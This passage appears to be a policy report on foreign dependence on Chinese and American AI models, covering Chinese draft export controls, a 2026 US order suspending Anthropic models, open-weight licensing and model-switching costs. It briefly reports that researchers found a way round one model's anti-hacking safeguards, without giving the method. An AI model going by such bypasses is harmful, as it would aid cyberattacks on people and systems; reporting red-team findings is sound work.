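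Existing ties are harder to rule out, because Belarus, Cuba and Russia are also on good terms with Beijing. Wang and Siler-Evans conclude that economic factors mattered as well as political alignment, but their statistical model could not fully separate the two. It controlled for political freedom within each country, but not for foreign policy or the availability of American services. They also doubted that diplomacy had much influence on ordinary users. Chinese embassies had published 401 announcements of AI cooperation, compared with 304 from American embassies, but few people choose a chatbot because of an embassy announcement. Commercial ties may have had more influence, since some Chinese phones come with DeepSeek already installed, according to EMARKETER.

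The timing is the best evidence against a purely political explanation. Before R1, Chinese chatbots had a meaningful share only in mainland China and Hong Kong, and their share elsewhere was unrelated to national income. Russia and Cuba were already friendly with China, but people there hardly used Chinese models. Use rose within weeks of the release of R1, a good free model, and the worldwide share then fell by half within six months, much faster than countries change their alliances. Political ties may still help to explain why R1 did better in Belarus than in Germany, partly because the same politics had kept ChatGPT out of Belarus.

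## What control does China keep over its open-weight models?

The visitors in RAND's figures reached DeepSeek's models through the company's website, which DeepSeek could close at any time. But neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can take back the weights of R1 from anyone who downloaded them in January 2025. China can still control whether its developers publish another version, on what terms, and what services they sell alongside it. In October 2026 the government proposed export rules that would give it a formal say in those decisions.

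### What a developer can still withhold

A developer can delete a model from its Hugging Face page, but not the copies that other people have made, and a permissive licence lets any of them repost the files. The developer cannot easily cancel the licence either. Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3, grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permissions. A user loses the accompanying patent rights only by suing someone for patent infringement over the model. The MIT licence has no clause letting the developer revoke it.

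Developers can set new terms for each new version of a model, because each comes with its own licence. They can also set stricter terms for large companies than for researchers and startups. Moonshot, for example, requires products that use Kimi K2 to credit the model if they exceed a certain number of users or amount of revenue. The licence for a successor could require payment, but it would not change the terms for companies that already have K2. DeepSeek has so far set no extra conditions for large users, since it released V4.1-Flash under the ordinary MIT licence.

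Enforcing a stricter licence would be difficult. The developer would have to find out that a company was using the model and then probably sue, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights. A successful claim would bring money or attribution, or perhaps a court order, but it would not let the developer switch the model off.

Providing support also gives a model's developer less power over its users than it gives Huawei over a mobile network. Weights do not wear out, and programmers outside the company write much of the software that runs them. A user who finds a fault can fine-tune the model to correct it. But the developer usually releases its own corrections in a new version, so a company that relies on it for improvements depends on what the developer chooses to publish.

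The Chinese government controls open-weight models through their developers. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Since DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were all released openly, he infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them.

The Chinese government can undo the sale of an AI company that has already left the country, but it has no comparable power over someone in Singapore who runs a copy of Qwen. 荣 (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, recounts that Manus, which developed its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited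 the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said that it had ended the deal and was operating independently again.

### Why China favours open release

The Chinese government supported openness before today's open-weight models existed. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2017. The research behind today's language models had only just appeared then, and the phrase referred broadly to open-source development and sharing technology across industries. Xi Jinping used the phrase again on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calling on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

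Webster disagrees with observers who took this line as a decision to favour open weights whatever the risk, because the second of the four views on AI that Xi presented was about security and "controllability". Xi also closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI also emphasises development and security equally. Webster thinks the leadership wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. The rules that followed three months later fit this view well, since they make open release easy but bring the largest models under export law.

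China also uses open models in its diplomacy. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes how China presents them as a global public good. The commerce ministry says China supports AI capacity-building in the Global South, and it has promised to ease technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025. A poor country can download a capable model for free, which makes this offer more concrete than most promises of technical cooperation.

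American limits on chip exports give China another motive for releasing open models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*, China cannot accumulate hardware as the United States does, so it compensates by releasing models and letting developers around the world improve them. Open weights may also help Chinese chipmakers, because engineers anywhere can adapt a published model to run on a Chinese chip. This weakens the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software most AI developers already use.

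The labs also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. A company with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, and an open release lets users run the current one on their own hardware. Webster adds that other startups learned from the attention DeepSeek received how much a release can help them attract investors and staff. Alibaba also benefits because people who build on Qwen may rent its cloud servers. Cheap open models press American companies to lower their prices, which suits both the labs and the Chinese government.

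### Is dependence the aim?

Some writers see a deliberate plan behind these releases. The IAPP article argues that the lasting winners in railways and electricity were those whose standards prevailed, and that China understands this and is trying to do the same in AI through open models. Compliance Week calls open weights China's most successful global distribution strategy, especially in the Global South.

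But the models' wide distribution doesn't show that the state planned it, and the order of events suggests that the state's role was looser. Webster thinks DeepSeek's success probably surprised many Chinese officials as much as it did foreigners. The State Council had encouraged openness in general terms, but the startups had strong reasons of their own to publish in 2025 and would probably have done so anyway. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed also suggests a looser role, because a state that depended on open flagships to bind foreign users would have had reason to object, yet the company went ahead.

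Open weights are also a poor way for a government to make foreigners dependent, because a published model gives users a permanent alternative to the developer's own service. A government with that aim would prefer hosted access.

The Jamestown Foundation's article quotes Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describing China's approach: "the government sets the stage, the market operates, and research does the heavy lifting". This is probably more accurate than calling it either a master plan or pure commerce. The labs released weights to win users, and officials came to value the foreign following this attracted. Officials might still use that following later, but their ability to do so depends on the legal powers they are now acquiring.

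### The July consultations

In June 2026 Chinese officials began private talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

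OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the ministry discussed limiting foreign users' ability to download weights while still letting them use Chinese models as a service, which would have left the developer in control. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials also considered making the theft or leaking of proprietary model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law.

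It is hard to tell how much of this came from concern about dangerous models. In an interview for *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said China might come to find the strongest models too dangerous to release openly because they could help hackers and makers of biological weapons. The evidence on hacking was mixed. RANE described GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, while Webster cited an American and British government analysis that rated the offensive abilities of recent Chinese models as lagging significantly.

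Fear of losing technology is a simpler explanation for much of the package. The ministry had asked companies how to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and promising startups, a question about ownership that has little to do with hackers. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech was also unsure whether the talk of controls reflected worry about AI risks or about leaks of know-how.

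Webster rejects another motive, that Beijing might fear dissidents using open models. Anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience online faces identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Industry argued against tight controls and seems to have had some effect. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* mentions companies' warnings to regulators. In *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), two lawyers who joined the drafting discussions said that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry developed and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. A state outlet has reason to present the process as friendly, but the draft published in October supports the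 lawyers' description, since it contained no ban on foreign downloads.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology invited comments on a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Their Announcement No. 48, reproduced in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), also introduced a temporary registration requirement that took effect the same day.

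The ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. In July 2025 they added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. The October draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine.

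The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on its "important data". Chinese law uses both terms for data that bear on national security and other major public interests, and core data is the more sensitive category. Outsiders usually cannot check what data a developer used for training, so this part of the draft leaves officials considerable discretion.

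For other large models, Rong's article lists three thresholds. A model's core technology becomes restricted if it meets any one of them:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities place it among the top ten models in the world

The compute and size thresholds can give different results for the same model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10^24, operations to train. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but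 the model would still be restricted because of its size.

The top-ten threshold matters most in the long run. A developer can avoid the size limit by building a smaller model, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong still counts V4-Pro as a top-ten model. Unlike the fixed numbers, this threshold cannot go out of date, because there will always be ten models at the top. It also covers the models that foreign users are most likely to want. However, it is the least predictable threshold, because tests rank models differently and a model's position changes whenever a competitor releases a better one.

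A model that crosses a threshold need not stay in China. According to the ministry's explanation, which 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) gives in full, the rules apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. They do not cover hosted access, because a foreign customer who queries a model through an API, app or website never receives the weights. They also do not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, or technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

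The rules cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad. The ministry offers "automatic licensing" in lower-risk cases, such as when a Chinese company uses its own cloud overseas. Publishing the weights of a new model also qualifies, and the ministry says approval should come almost as soon as a company files. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise distinguishes past open releases, which are outside the rules, from future ones, which qualify for an automatic licence.

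The draft therefore places no new burden on hosted access, where the developer keeps the most control. An open release, which gives up that control, would need a licence, though an easy one to get. The reason may be purely legal, since hosted access involves no transfer of technology. But the state's new power would still apply mainly to the models that foreign users could otherwise have run without China's help.

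Automatic licensing also gives the government a chance to intervene. A company must report a release beforehand, and the ministries intend to keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. If they later wanted to stop the release of a particular class of models, they could replace automatic approval with case-by-case review. They have not said they plan to, and 玉渊谭天 presents the measures as evidence that China still encourages openness.

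The ministry says that the revision does not target any country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan, who defends the catalogue as ordinary practice and as a way to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. The promise of easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, complicates the ministry's claim to neutrality because it ties access to Chinese technology partly to membership. The benefit covers only cooperation on capacity-building, shared technology and rule-making, and anyone may still download an open model whether or not their government has joined.

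### Registration and the wait for final rules

The registration duty already applies and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. A company must register before it exports a listed technology by transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology for use abroad or passing into foreign control. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, and it reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price.

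This procedure suits a sale to one customer better than an open release, which has no single recipient and no price. It has not stopped open releases. 玉渊谭天 reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weights became public the same week, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5 November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B in December.

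The comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the thresholds and automatic licences remain proposals, but companies still have to register in the meantime. According to 玉渊谭天, companies now mainly want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow. Developers of the largest models have the most reason to want it.

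### Kimi K3 and a successor of the same size

Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and so exceeds the size threshold. Its weights were public before the announcement, however, and Rong concludes that the new rules would not restrict the open version in substance. Suppose Moonshot now trains a successor of exactly the same size, without using core or important data. If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, the two models would fall under different rules:

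| Moonshot's plan | Kimi K3, already public | Unpublished successor |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access through its API | No export licence | No export licence |
| Publish the weights | Already done | Automatic licence |
| Run the model on its own cloud abroad | No export licence | Automatic licence possible |
| Install the model on a foreign bank's servers | No export licence | Licence needed, which the ministry could refuse |

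The exemption for K3 covers what Moonshot has published, but probably not its unpublished training methods. Moonshot might still need a licence to sell those to a foreign company. This requirement would matter little to a bank that only wants to run K3, but a great deal to a company that hopes to learn how to build the next version.

Once Moonshot publishes the successor, that model will be in the public domain, as K3 is. The foreign bank could then download it without waiting for a private installation licence, and changing the catalogue later would not recover the file. A software company in Jakarta could fine-tune either model and sell the derivative in Indonesia. Under the ministry's test, this should not need a Chinese licence, because the technology would no longer be moving out of China.

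The government's decision therefore matters most after a model is trained and before its weights are published. If the government blocked publication of the successor's weights, the bank could keep using K3 but would have to use the newer model through Moonshot's API, leaving Moonshot in control of the service. The pressure on the bank would depend on whether another developer offered an equally good model and on the cost of switching to it.

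## What control does the United States keep over its models?

Most leading American models are available only through hosted access, so foreign users already depend on the developer as that bank would depend on Moonshot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each end a customer's access within hours. Whether Washington could make them do so was theoretical until 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models.

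### The June 2026 order

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

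The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

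The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws. The company later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the US government has no power to switch off.

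A political dispute made the government's motive harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

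The Commerce Department lifted its licence requirements in two steps. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

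Fable came back with a new filter that Anthropic had worked on with the government. The filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also sends more of the harmless coding requests to an older model. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security.

The episode is therefore relevant to all three tests of dependence. The US government forced a withdrawal, and the settlement changed how the product behaved. As for observation, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that American companies control, even when it is stored abroad.

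### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in private, that it now needs a licence, without the public consultation that new regulations usually require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those earlier letters concerned particular customers, and none had covered every foreigner.

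The letter cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under a separate regulation, covers exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes the letter's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and cites an expert who said the department had never used the first power.

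The claim that access is an export was the weakest part of the legal case. A user in Jakarta sends text to Anthropic and gets text back, but the model's weights never leave the company's servers. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of software was not an export as long as no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that authority.

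Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might answer. A foreign laboratory could distil a model by querying it on a massive scale, so giving it access might amount to handing over the technology. But a skilled programmer can similarly reconstruct part of the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, and export rules still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

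Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, arguing that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use hacking tools that are already controlled. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and whether they worked was the point in dispute.

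Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June and asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A week later, after daily talks with Anthropic, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement without settling whether access is an export.

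### How allies and customers reacted

The order badly affected American allies because some had been using these models for defence. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos through Anthropic's security programme. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

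The order overshadowed talks on AI at the G7 summit in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American admission that advanced models can be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes his alternative: releasing the most advanced models abroad through "trusted partners".

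Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or a clumsy one, but was certainly not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts mostly support him, since the order singled out no ally and Americans lost access too. But a British hospital using the model loses access whether or not the order was aimed at Britain.

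Switching to another American company would have offered little protection. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, but on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the US government, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports.

Business customers were shaken but had few alternatives. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market. In the same research, 43% still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty, and Warner says most executives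 he speaks to do too.

### Did the order push users towards open weights?

Chinese developers saw an opportunity in the order. Within days, Zhipu launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and said publicly that frontier intelligence should not be subject to sudden withdrawal. Gordon reports that Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% in one day.

OpenRouter's traffic moved in the same direction. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares developers' weekly shares of tokens before and after the order:

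| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu | about 0% | about 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |

The study concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but the order is only one possible cause. Zhipu had a new, cheap and capable model to sell, and would probably have gained users that month anyway. DeepSeek and Google also lost share, though the order did not apply to them. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built much on it. Anthropic's share fell by just 1.5 percentage points from its level in the first week of June, before Fable's release.

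The trend also began before the order. Gordon notes that the four most used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week of the announcement. The order may have affected planning more than immediate use, because it gave companies a concrete reason to keep a second model ready. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who advised multinational companies to include the loss of an AI model in their business continuity plans.

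Some of the new open-weight models were American. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes the July releases from Thinking Machines and Nvidia as part of an effort to fight back against Chinese developers.

### Why published weights escape export controls

American export rules do not cover technology or software that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The Harvard Law Review essay traces this exemption to free-speech values in the First Amendment. Even without the exemption, a licence requirement could not bring back files already published.

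The Biden administration kept this exemption in its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, put model weights on the control list. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that China's ministries chose for their draft of October 2026. Companies in 18 partner countries would have had easier access. The rule did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the best published model.

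Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The rule would have controlled transfers of weights but not ordinary use through an API, which the administration's own order to Anthropic covered a year later.

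American and Chinese controls now differ mainly in how they treat hosted access and new releases:

| Action | United States | China, under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Letting foreigners query a model | Usually free; Washington stopped it for two models in June 2026 | No licence |
| Sending closed weights abroad | Individual orders, since the general rule is gone | Licence for the largest and best models |
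| Publishing new weights | No licence | Automatic licence for the largest and best models |
| Using weights already published | No licence | No licence |

The US government might still try to stop an American developer from publishing a model it considered dangerous, although such an order would probably face a free-speech challenge. After publication, it would be too late to stop the model from spreading, as Meta found with Llama.

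In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described a system they called ChatBIT. Some of them were from the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama model, with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use. The company said the army's use was unauthorised, but it could not disable the copy and had little prospect of enforcing its licence against a Chinese military institute.

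The case shows more about control than about military advantage. The model was small and old, and Meta said one outdated version was irrelevant given how much China invests in AI. But a better model would have been just as hard to control once released. A company in Jakarta with its own copy of Muse Spark Open or gpt-oss is as safe from being cut off by Washington as one with a copy of Qwen is from being cut off by Beijing.

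### Chips and developers' own bans

Users who host a model themselves still depend on American companies, which design most of the advanced chips that large models run best on. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in third countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres must identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia and other listed countries. Data centres that provide significant computing power to such companies are also subject to a new licence requirement.

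The rule also affects people with no connection to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the department thinks buyers there may pass them on. Qualifying users with American headquarters are exempt. The software company in Jakarta can therefore download the largest Qwen3 model without permission, but may need Washington's permission to get the server it runs on, which a small Qwen model doesn't require. Renting from an American cloud company's local data centre could be easier, but the company would again have an American host.

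American developers also decide for themselves which countries to serve. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong. Such gaps leave the market to DeepSeek, as the earlier figures for Belarus, Cuba and Russia show. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group can therefore lose access without any government order.

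Developers' bans can also apply to users in allied countries. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 gave people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the versions that process images. Meta was complaining at the time about uncertainty in European regulation. Europeans could still use products that others had built on those versions.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also wants foreigners to use more of its AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American technology. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

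Groups of companies propose the packages. Each must include chips, servers, data storage, cloud services, networks, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to and say who would build, own and operate the data centres. If the Commerce Department selects a package, government agencies can offer loans, loan guarantees, investment, insurance against political risk and diplomatic support.

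The order formally requires sellers to comply with American export controls, limits on investment abroad and rules about who may use the technology. In practice, these conditions also affect buyers, since a foreign data centre would have to screen its customers as Washington requires. The administration's AI Action Plan of the same month adds a political condition, offering the full AI stack to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance".

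A package like this would create far more dependence than a subscription to one model. The buyer could replace the model fairly easily, but would still rely on American chips, cloud software and maintenance. Buying the package would also send a clearer signal than most purchases, because the seller's government has publicly said what it thinks the purchase means. The programme allows open-weight models, which the Action Plan encourages partly for their geopolitical value. A buyer that insisted on them would keep at least one layer under its own control.

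### Is the United States the safer supplier?

The American case rests on legal limits on the government. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly contradicted the administration on the day of the order, the press published the secret letter within four days, members of Congress demanded reasons and a customer went to court. Access to Fable returned in under three weeks. A Chinese developer could hardly contradict its government so publicly, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. China's National Intelligence Law also obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, while American authorities often need a court order to obtain a company's data.

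These advantages helped foreign users less than they might seem to. The criticism and the lawsuit came after Anthropic had cut everyone off, and the restrictions ended because the company negotiated with officials. Courts also have less power here than in most areas of American law, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for judicial review. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but foreigners abroad have fewer constitutional rights to rely on and cannot vote for the members of Congress who ask the questions.

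Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a research organisation in Washington, writes in a 2026 article that the United States has shown that access to AI is a lever of foreign policy, and that allies who build on American models are at its mercy. That is probably too strong a conclusion to draw from a single order that lasted less than three weeks and that officials justified on security grounds. But Beijing has not yet cut off foreign users of a leading model in this way, so the United States has the worse public record on withdrawing access.

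Some critics want to depend on neither power. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that he did not want a world divided between two hegemons. But independence is expensive, and the models from Mistral, the strongest European developer, still trail the leading American ones. Warner considers complete independence too expensive and strategically misguided. He advises European companies to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and to control the parts of the AI stack that matter most. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford wants Europe to build smaller, more efficient models, and questions whether closing a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of an all-out race.

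## How hard is it to switch to another model?

Dependence gives a supplier state leverage only if leaving is costly. That cost depends less on whether a model is Chinese or American than on how deeply the adopter has built it into its products. Some of the work carries over to a new base model:

| Part of the switch | What carries over | What starts again |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training examples | The trained weights |
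| Prompts and tools | Plain instructions and the tools themselves | Wording tuned to one model, formats for tool requests |
| Testing | Test questions and grading rules | Every result |
| Approvals | The company's checklists | Reviews of the new model's privacy, licence and security |
| Hardware software | Common programs for running models on the same chips | Code written for one make of chip or one cloud |

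While the work is under way, the company also has to run an old model, a stopgap or nothing at all.

### Retraining, prompts and tests

Fine-tuning is the hardest part to carry over to another model. Companies often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits only one base model because other models' weights have different values and are arranged differently. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) converted adapters between small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without retraining. The converted adapters improved test scores by 0.85% on average, compared with 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the new model. These gains are too small to show whether the method would preserve the fine-tuning in a real product, so a company that changes its base model should still expect to train again.

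Retraining can be cheap if the company has kept its training examples. In 2026 AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, built a new version on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that adapting the 120-billion-parameter model took 187 hours on 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and a final stage took another 24 hours on about 112 chips. That is roughly 8,700 chip-hours, or about $35,000 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. Salaries, failed attempts and data preparation would add to the cost. AI Singapore could use its own instruction data and test suite, SEA-HELM, because neither depends on the base model. The adapted model scored 63.4 on SEA-HELM, compared with 49.3 for the original Nemotron model.

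A new base model can also be worse at something the old one did well. Models read text in units called tokens, and Nemotron's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did, so the model can take in less text at once in those languages. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing other parts of the model too.

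Prompts usually still work after a switch, but fine adjustments to one model's behaviour usually don't carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on others, and accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 1.4% on average. Even a small number of failures can break a product. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, whose software searches business databases, twice switched OpenAI models. With the old prompts, the new models passed 97.3% and 98% of Tursio's tests. Some of the failures were answers in a format the software could not read. New prompts brought the second model back to 100%. The first migration took a couple of months, but with a proper test set the work took a couple of weeks.

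Connections to tools also need changes, because models format their tool requests differently. Developers sometimes reduce this problem by copying one another's formats. According to the migration guide from Liquid AI, an American developer, the company's LFM3 models use the same tool-request parser as Qwen's coding models, while its older models needed their own.

Switching to a model with a higher average score still requires new tests. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. Upgrades raised the average score by as much as 7.3 percentage points, but the newer models did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. A bank would need to run its own test to learn whether its customers ask questions like those.

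### How three kinds of adopter switch

A company that queries a hosted model usually has little code to change. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 5,139 changes that programmers made to public software when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Programs that only sent prompts needed a median of six new lines. But an estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and only 27% of those came within a month of it. Some of the programs were probably no longer in use, so businesses may switch sooner than these figures suggest.

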